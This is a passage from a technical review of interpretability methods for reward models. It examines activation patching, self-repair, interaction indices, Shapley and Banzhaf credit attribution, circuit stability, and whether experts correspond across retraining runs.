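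The two models were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single reward head, and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, with one attention block and one MLP per layer, for a total of 64 components. Nadaf analysed about 695 RewardBench preference pairs per model, but patched only the first pair in each of three categories. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, so patching the full set would have taken about two weeks per model.

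| Preference pair | Skywork: rank correlation | ArmoRM: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

These correlations compare the sizes of the contributions and the patching effects, ignoring sign. Three of the six correlations have p-values below 0.05, and all three are negative. But those p-values are calculated as if the 64 components of one network were independent data, and they don't apply to other preference pairs. Nadaf acknowledges that each figure is based on one pair.

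The contributions themselves are better supported. In both models and all three categories, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects were at the start of the network, with 30.31 for the first MLP, 11.53 for the second and 6.09 for the first attention part.

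Nadaf reports that patching the late MLPs had almost no effect and suggests that parallel paths compensate for them. This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the reward head come after it. If we ignore the normalisation, replacing the last MLP's output at the last token must change the reward by exactly the difference between the old and new outputs' contributions.

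A more likely cause is how the method lines up the two responses. It copies outputs position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the chosen response keeps its original values. The last MLP can affect the reward only through that token, so patching this MLP has no effect in that case. If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the chosen response receives a value from partway through the rejected one.

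The early effects also look inflated. Replacing all the outputs together should move the reward by about the margin, which averaged 6.4 in absolute value on Skywork's helpfulness pairs, but patching the first MLP alone moved it by 30.31. The patch adds the first MLP's output for one word to a stream that still holds the embedding of a different word, a mixture that probably never occurred in training. Nadaf's library includes a check for such unnatural states, but the comparison used ordinary patching.

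There are good theoretical reasons to expect contributions and removal effects to differ in reward models, but these six correlations don't show by how much. A better test would use many pairs of equal length that differ in only a few words, and patch the last token separately.

Contributions work well in another experiment in the same paper. Nadaf added directions for six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, to Skywork's stream and measured the change in reward per unit added. Dividing this slope by the direction's alignment with w gives between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six. By default, the library adds the direction after the last layer, where no later layer can respond to it, so algebraically the slope should be nearly proportional to the alignment.

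*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looked for neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with biases such as a preference for long responses. In two reward models, most of these neurons were in the early layers. An analyst who inspected only the largest contributors would probably overlook these neurons.

### ArmoRM without its gate

A further limitation is that ArmoRM's mean correlation of −0.027 describes an equal-weight average of its 19 objectives rather than the gated score it outputs. This is because Nadaf's library, by default, uses the plain mean of the objectives' weight vectors as the reward direction and measures patching effects along that direction.

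Even the sign of a coefficient can differ. The plain mean gives verbosity a coefficient of 1/19, or about +0.05, but the gate and the length correction together gave it −0.109 in the ArmoRM demonstration about synonyms for "beautiful".

Nadaf also found that Skywork's preference reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, compared with 64 to 78% for ArmoRM. Nadaf interprets this difference as a sign of gating, but the gate's weights can't have caused it because the measurement doesn't include them.

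Nadaf avoids including the gate because its weights change with the prompt, so no single direction fits all inputs. For one preference pair, however, a single direction is enough. The total is linear in the 19 scores once the prompt is fixed, so

w(x) = Σ c_i(x) w_i, summed over the 19 objectives,

where w_i is the weight vector of objective i and c_i(x) is its coefficient after gating and the length correction. Patching between the two responses doesn't disturb these coefficients either. The gate works from the prompt's internal state, and a token's state depends only on the tokens before it, so that state is identical for both responses. Zeroing a component is different, because it can change the prompt's state and with it the gate.

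### How language models compensate for a missing part

The evidence for compensation comes from language models. McGrath and colleagues removed one part of a layer at a time from a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They measured contributions by the logit of the model's preferred next word, which is its score before conversion to a probability. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which they called the Hydra effect.

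Late MLPs compensated in another way. They lowered the logit of the preferred word in the intact model, but lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the word was removed. At middle layers, the two forms of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a component that directly adds 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text and measured

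self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Several families of models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct word's logit.

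Some of this repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the normalisation divides everything else by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. If S′ is the stream's size after the removal, the same algebra for a reward gives

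change in reward = (S/S′ − 1)(r − b) + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect.

Suppose r − b is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The reward changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the normalisation repairs part of the loss. If r − b is −10, the reward changes by −0.20 − 0.51 = −0.71, so the normalisation makes the loss worse. The logit of a correct word is usually positive, but rewards are often negative, so results about repair in language models may not carry over to reward networks.

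The removal rule also affects the result. Rushing and Nanda advise against zeroing because it changes the size of the residual stream the most. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) nevertheless uses zeroing for neurons in reward models, because replacing their activations with averages gave more variable results across models. Lower variance is an advantage, but it doesn't show that zeroing measures the effect correctly.

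### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components oppose an earlier one all the time. In their account, much of what looks like repair after the earlier component is removed is the end of that opposition, rather than a reaction to damage.

They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a nearly identical one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. The team then changed the core's signal in steps. A dose λ of 1 leaves the core as it was, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. At each dose they measured how much another component r supported the verdict, and found that this was close to a straight line:

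E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the support that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ_r measures how the support changes with the core's signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ_r reliably different from zero. It was negative in 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive in the other 16, which they call relays. They chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical.

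A counterweight can look like an idle backup, which switches on when the core fails. If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −0.5, the component adds nothing in the intact model and 0.5 when λ is 0. A single removal can't distinguish the two, but intermediate doses can. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. This is good evidence for a gradual response, though other smooth curves could also fit.

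The main experiments cover only one true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, an older language model, on a task about names. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. In the true-or-false task, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined. This may not conflict with the estimate of around 30%, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the stream the way removing a head does.

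### What a negative interaction means

These accounts give different meanings to the same interaction score. In the table, an early and a late component affect a reward, and removing a component means zeroing it. The late component is either a relay that passes on the early component's signal, a backup that works only when the early component is missing, or a counterweight that cancels 70% of what the early component adds.

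| Late component | Contributions: early, late | Loss from removing early | Loss from removing late | Loss from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Backup | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Counterweight | 1, −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Backups and counterweights both have negative interactions, but only a backup can replace the early component. Removing only the late component distinguishes them, because the reward stays the same if that component is a backup and rises if it is a counterweight. An idle counterweight like the one with own_r = 0.5 would still look like a backup on this test, so the analyst would also need to test intermediate doses.

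The normalisation can produce a negative interaction between components that don't affect each other. Suppose two components each add 1 along w, the rest of the stream has length 1 at right angles to w, and the normalisation divides by the stream's length. The reward is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 with both components, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with one, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 0.89 − 0.71 − 0.71 + 0 ≈ −0.52.

Under the counterweight account, the size of an interaction also depends on the removal rule. Moving the core from a dose of 1 to λ changes component r's support, which gives an interaction of roughly

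E_r(1) − E_r(λ) = γ_r (1 − λ).

A neuron's dose is zero at the midpoint between its values on a statement and its partner, so zeroing the neuron gives a different dose unless that midpoint is zero. If the core's value is 4 on one statement and 2 on its partner, the midpoint is 3. Zeroing the core gives a dose of −3 for the first statement, which reverses the signal, and +3 for the second, which strengthens it. With a γ_r of −0.5, the formula gives interactions of −2 and +1. Ahmad and colleagues confirmed the law only for doses between −1 and 1, so these sizes are unreliable. But even the sign of an interaction could depend on how the analyst removes the component.

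### Interactions measured in GPT-2

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured such interactions in GPT-2 small on a similar task. A sentence mentions two people and then repeats one name, and the model has to supply the other. The researchers took the difference between the two names' logits as the output, and replaced a head's original value with its value on a sentence with unrelated names.

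The analysis treats one head and the rest of the model as two players. Restoring the head in an otherwise corrupted run measures its effect alone, and corrupting it in an otherwise intact run measures its leave-one-out effect. The interaction between the head and the rest is the leave-one-out effect minus the effect alone. For one head that copies the correct name, the effect alone was 2.575 and the leave-one-out effect was only 0.294, so the interaction was −2.281.

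A head's negative interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which components it interacts with. Earlier researchers had classed four heads as backups for the name-copying heads, and all four had negative interactions with the rest of the model. But removing the name-copying heads hardly changed the effect of three of them. Positive interactions are also ambiguous, because they occurred both in heads that detect the repeated name, which do almost nothing alone, and in two heads that push towards the wrong name.

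Interactions between groups can make a larger removal less harmful than a smaller one. Removing the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the 26 in place, the other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44. Without the 26, they lowered it by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.44 + 1.08 = +2.52. (The paper prints it as −2.52, because it counts extra damage from joint removal as positive.)

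Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that a head's interaction with the rest is at most the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves between the two inputs, how far the rest moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. The rankings from the two kinds of patching had a correlation of 0.996 when the inputs differed by one word, but as low as 0.10 on tasks with larger changes. Chosen and rejected responses often differ in most of their words, so patching between them in a reward model will probably involve large interactions.

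### Correcting the gradient estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, which calculates how the output M changes with each component's activation a. If patching would change the activation by δ, the estimate is

∇M·δ.

This is accurate only if M is nearly a straight line along the change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

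∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. A program can calculate the product Hδ without constructing H, which takes one additional backward pass per component. If the change is large, the method can also divide it into K steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

Zhang and Wang tested this on the heads of language models with up to nine billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

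| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The correction usually helps a great deal, but on Pythia-410M a single step more than doubled the error because the activation changed too much for the approximation to be accurate. On factual questions, most of the error remained even after five steps.

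A large ratio of the correction to the original estimate, ignoring signs, also suggests that the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. In a test on GPT-2, correcting only the components with a ratio above 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

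None of this measures interactions between components. Suppose a reward is the product of two activations, p and q, and patching changes them by δ_p and δ_q. Changing both alters the reward by

q δ_p + p δ_q + δ_p δ_q.

The first two terms are the exact effects of the single patches, so they need no correction. The last term appears only when both components change, and it comes from the parts of H that link one component to another. Zhang and Wang don't calculate these parts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components.

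The method needs only a smooth output, so it should work with a reward in place of a logit, although the published tests cover only language models. An analyst could use it to screen all 695 of Nadaf's preference pairs, then use exact patching only for the components that matter most. Patching every pair of Skywork's 64 components would take 2,016 runs per preference pair, or about 16 hours at the speed Nadaf reports. Patching only the pairs among the ten components with the largest effects would take 45 runs, or about 20 minutes.

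## Stability under noise, duplicated experts and retraining

Some changes to a reward model leave every preference unchanged, so there is a good case that the credits shouldn't change either. Noisy measurements and new training runs do change the numbers, but an explanation that rarely remains stable under them is of little use. The attributions in earlier sections differ greatly in which of these changes they are stable under.

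### Constants that change no preference

Suppose expert k's score gains a constant c_k(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Its contribution contrast becomes

π_k(x) [r_k(x, y_w) + c_k(x) − r_k(x, y_l) − c_k(x)] = π_k(x) [r_k(x, y_w) − r_k(x, y_l)].

The constant cancels because both responses have the same router weight, as they always do when the router reads only the prompt. Under zeroing and rescaling, the constant also cancels from the margin of every coalition, so the game and every value and interaction index computed from it stay the same.

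Adding a constant to one expert's scores does change the credits for a single response. Under zeroing, only that expert's credit changes, but under rescaling the other experts' credits change too. If a developer adds 5 to all of expert A's scores in the three-expert example, A's Shapley value rises by 3.62, while B's falls by 0.67 and C's by 0.45.

Preference data can't determine these constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the rewards leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. The loss that Wang and colleagues use has zero gradient with respect to such a constant in any expert's scores, so two training runs could end with the same contrasts but different raw scores.

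Fixing the level of the total reward wouldn't help. Adding 5 to A's scores and subtracting 8.33 from B's changes the total by 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 on this prompt, but the credits found by zeroing each expert shift by 2.5 units from B to A. An analyst who needs credits for one response can first subtract each expert's average score over several other responses to the same prompt, which removes the constants. Subtracting an average over the whole dataset removes only the part of each constant that is the same for every prompt.

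If the router also reads the response, as in PrefMoE, the constant can change the model's preferences, so the credits should change too.

Contrasts can still change under a different rewriting. Suppose two experts each have a weight of 0.5 on every prompt and a margin of +1 on some pair, so their contrasts are 0.5 each. If the developer adds a function of the response to one expert's score and subtracts it from the other's, every final reward stays the same, but the margins could become +4 and −2, and the contrasts +2 and −1. The training loss differs between the two models, because the average of the experts' probabilities falls from 73% to 55%.

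### Splitting an expert in two

A developer can replace expert A with two identical copies without changing the model's output. Each copy keeps A's scores, and the developer lowers each copy's input to the router's softmax by log 2, so each copy gets a weight of 0.25 instead of A's original 0.5. Near-duplicates also arise on their own, as with the three experts in *Beyond Routing Weights* that share one description.

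Under zeroing, each half gets 0.5, the two together get 1.0 as before, and B and C keep their credits. Rescaling gives these results:

| Method | A: whole, then both halves | B: before, after | C: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2.10, 1.40 | −0.39, −0.39 | −0.98, −0.98 |
| Shapley | 2.39, 2.61 | −0.35, −0.59 | −2.14, −2.12 |
| Banzhaf | 2.57, 2.57 | −0.18, −0.53 | −1.97, −1.94 |

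Splitting A changes the Shapley value because it changes how often B joins each coalition. B raises the margin, by 1.8, only when it joins C in A's absence. When A is whole, this happens in one order out of six. When A is split, C must come first and B second, ahead of both halves of A, which happens in one order out of twelve.

A's total Banzhaf value doesn't change, because the Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, the axiom that Tsai and colleagues use for merged players. But the axiom guarantees this only for players that the analyst splits or merges. B's Banzhaf value changes by 0.35, more than its Shapley value does. Leave-one-out effects, by contrast, stay the same for B and C, but A's total falls by a third because each half partly compensates when the other is removed.

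Interaction indices follow the same pattern. The Banzhaf interaction between A and B is −1.16, and the interactions of the two halves of A with B add up to the same figure. The Shapley interaction changes from −1.16 to −1.07 after the split. The halves have a Banzhaf interaction of −1.48 with each other, which correctly indicates that they are redundant. But the interaction between A and B is almost as low, even though they prefer opposite responses, so comparing the experts' scores directly is a better way to find duplicates.

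With zeroing, splitting A into halves leaves the credits for the margin unchanged but changes some of the credits for the winner. In the winner game, where the output is 1 if the rejected response wins, the two halves together keep A's Shapley value of −1/3, but B's value falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and C's rises from 2/3 to 5/6. The values of B and C change because C can overturn A's preference when only half of A is present, and B can't. Before the split, A was either wholly present or wholly absent, and B and C had the same effect in both cases.

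### Grouped players

Guillermo Owen proposed a remedy in 1977. The analyst sorts the players into groups, then averages each player's marginal effects over only the orders in which the members of each group join one after another. The result, called the Owen value, gives each group the Shapley value it would have if the groups were the players.

If the two halves of A form a group, B never joins a coalition that contains just one of them. The credits return to 2.39 for the halves together, −0.35 for B and −2.14 for C, and each half gets 1.20. Merging the halves would restore the same totals, but the Owen value also divides credit within a group of similar but not identical components, such as ArmoRM's two helpfulness ratings.

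The method assumes that the analyst knows the right groups beforehand, and a wrong grouping can distort credit more than the duplication does. Grouping B with C and leaving A unsplit lowers A's credit from 2.39 to 2.05, a larger change than splitting A caused. Similarity is also a matter of degree, since two experts may agree on coding prompts but disagree on medical ones. The Owen value is also of little use for predicting the effect of deleting one member of a group, because it credits players outside the group using only coalitions that contain all of the group or none of it.

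### Rankings under noise

The output v(S) can be noisy. A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same response, or the analyst may have to retrain the model for each coalition. Wang and Jia study the second case in *Data Banzhaf*, with training examples as the players.

They ask how much noise a ranking can absorb. Call players i and j distinguishable by τ if, at every coalition size, having i in place of j raises the output by at least τ on average. The safety margin is the smallest change to the coalition values that can undo the ranking of at least one such pair, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all coalitions. For n players, the published margins are

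- τ for leave-one-out effects;
- τ (n − 1) / √(Σ 1 / C(n − 2, k)), summed over k = 0, …, n − 2, for Shapley values;
- τ 2^(n/2 − 1) for Banzhaf values, the largest of any semivalue.

(By the stated definition, all three should be smaller by a factor of √2, because the noise can raise one coalition's value while lowering another's. Their ratios are unaffected.)

The same ratios hold for ordinary random errors. The last column gives the standard deviation of the error in the difference between two credits when the analyst measures every coalition once, with independent errors of standard deviation s.

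| Method | Margin, 3 experts | Margin, 20 experts | Error in a difference, 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | 1.41s |
| Shapley | 1.41τ | 13τ | 0.11s |
| Banzhaf | 1.41τ | 512τ | 0.003s |

With three experts, the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equally robust. With 20, the Banzhaf value is much more robust because it spreads its weight evenly over about a million measurements, while the Shapley value puts a lot of weight on the few smallest and largest coalitions. An analyst who can take only a few thousand measurements will get larger errors than one who measures every coalition, but the Banzhaf value can also be estimated efficiently from a sample. The estimate for an expert is the average output of the sampled coalitions that contain it minus the average of those that don't, so every measurement helps to estimate every expert's credit.

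Wang and Jia valued 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. But a more stable ranking isn't always more accurate. When they used the values to detect mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value had a higher F1 score than the Shapley value on eight and a lower one on four, with one tie. On a fraud dataset, the F1 score was 0.65 for the Shapley value and 0.47 for the Banzhaf value.

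The theorem also doesn't cover two cases that matter for reward models. The first is a pair of experts in which one is more useful in small coalitions and the other in large ones. The second is Banzhaf values that an analyst has normalised to sum to the margin, because these are no longer semivalues. If noise changes the sign of the normalising factor, their whole ranking reverses.

In many gated reward models, every coalition's margin is exact once the analyst has stored the experts' scores, so the only uncertainty comes from which preference pairs are in the dataset. Under zeroing, all three methods give each expert its mean contribution contrast. A new sample of pairs therefore moves all three sets of credits by the same amount, and the Banzhaf value has no advantage in stability.

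### Noise in interaction scores

Wang and Jia's theorem concerns credits for single players, but part of the argument also applies to pairs. A pair's interaction is a weighted average of discrete derivatives, each computed from four coalition values that none of the pair's other derivatives use. If the errors in these values are independent and of equal size s, the average is least noisy when all the weights are equal, as in the Banzhaf interaction index. With 20 experts, the Banzhaf index has an error of 0.004s, compared with 0.15s for the Shapley interaction index and 2s for a single derivative near the full model.

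This argument covers the noise in one pair's score, which is enough to judge whether the score's sign is reliable. Ranking different pairs would need a separate argument, because their derivatives share coalitions. The pairwise equivalent of distinguishability is also harder to satisfy, since the average derivative must have the same sign at every coalition size. In the winner game, the derivatives for B and C average to zero, so even slight noise can decide whether the pair looks synergistic or redundant.

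### Circuits found twice in the same model

Attributions inside a network can vary considerably even when the model stays fixed. Researchers studying a network's internals often look for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. A common method, EAP-IG, scores each connection with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. It then averages each connection's scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring connections.

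Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how often this procedure finds the same circuit in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When they resampled the dataset with replacement 100 times, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

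The variation comes partly from the method's settings and partly from the effects themselves, which differ across inputs. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one change of settings on a task about comparing years produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. When the team measured the effects of removing connections from GPT-2 small directly, instead of approximating them with gradients, the standard deviation of an effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With the approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

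Low overlap can exaggerate how much the credits moved. A connection just above the cutoff can drop out of the circuit after a tiny change in its score, and some of the Llama circuits had fewer than ten connections. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core may exist inside a fluctuating circuit. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

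A better estimate removes part of the variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, even if the activation changed in only one step. Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps and stays constant in the second, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, although the activation changed the output by 2. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by that step's change and gets 2. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

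Other variation reflects real differences in what the model does. Wu and colleagues found that models used different circuits for prompts built from different sentence templates. When GPT-2 small matched verbs to subjects, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. The overlap of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts may not conflict with this, because they didn't paraphrase the verb task and they compared circuits averaged over datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If reward models behave similarly, credits averaged over many kinds of prompt may describe a mixture of circuits that the model doesn't use for any of them.

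Neither team retrained the language models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) did not retrain its image classifiers either. It reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 random seeds, but those seeds control which parts of the data the method randomly deletes while searching for a circuit. The result therefore shows that the search is repeatable, but a classifier retrained from scratch might have a different circuit.

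### Do the same experts come back?

Retraining raises a difficulty that the other changes don't, because there is no reason to expect expert 3 in one run to correspond to expert 3 in the next. Averaging over seeds avoids this difficulty but doesn't resolve it. For example, the purity that Wang and colleagues report for their sparse model is an average over three runs, and it would be just as high if one run divided the academic questions into science and humanities and another divided them by difficulty.

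Category coverage averaged 100% over the three runs of the sparse model, so each of the four categories had at least one expert in every run. Coverage was 67% without the penalties and 42% for MiCRo. The broad division of labour therefore recurs across runs of the sparse model. But coverage, like purity, measures only the routing, not how the experts judge responses.

An analyst has to match experts between runs before comparing them individually. *PRISM* (2026) trains a vision model with experts to learn from several existing models, called teachers. It uses Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the best total fit. After matching, similar groups of experts served the same teachers in each run, with sharper divisions in the early and middle layers than in the deepest layer.

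Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, looked at what the experts compute as well as what they receive. They trained image models with 4, 8 or 16 experts, using ten different seeds for each size. For every expert, they measured how differently it represented each pair of 1,854 images, then grouped the experts from all ten runs by the similarity of these measurements. In the four-expert models, two groups fitted best, one for animate and organic things and one for artificial objects, and the same split dominated in the larger models. Four groups would have been more natural if each of the four experts had recurred in every run. The coarse division recurred across runs, but the finer features that experts responded to could vary.

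Both studies concern vision models, and neither compares credits. Testing this on gated reward models would take little compute because only the linear experts and the router need retraining. An analyst could train the model with several seeds, compute contribution contrasts on the same preference pairs, match the experts using half of the pairs and compare their credits on the other half. Separate halves are needed because 20 experts can be matched in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and the best match will show some agreement even between unrelated experts. One-to-one matching would fail where a single expert in one run has the same function as two experts in another. The analyst should then compare the single expert's credit with the total for the two.
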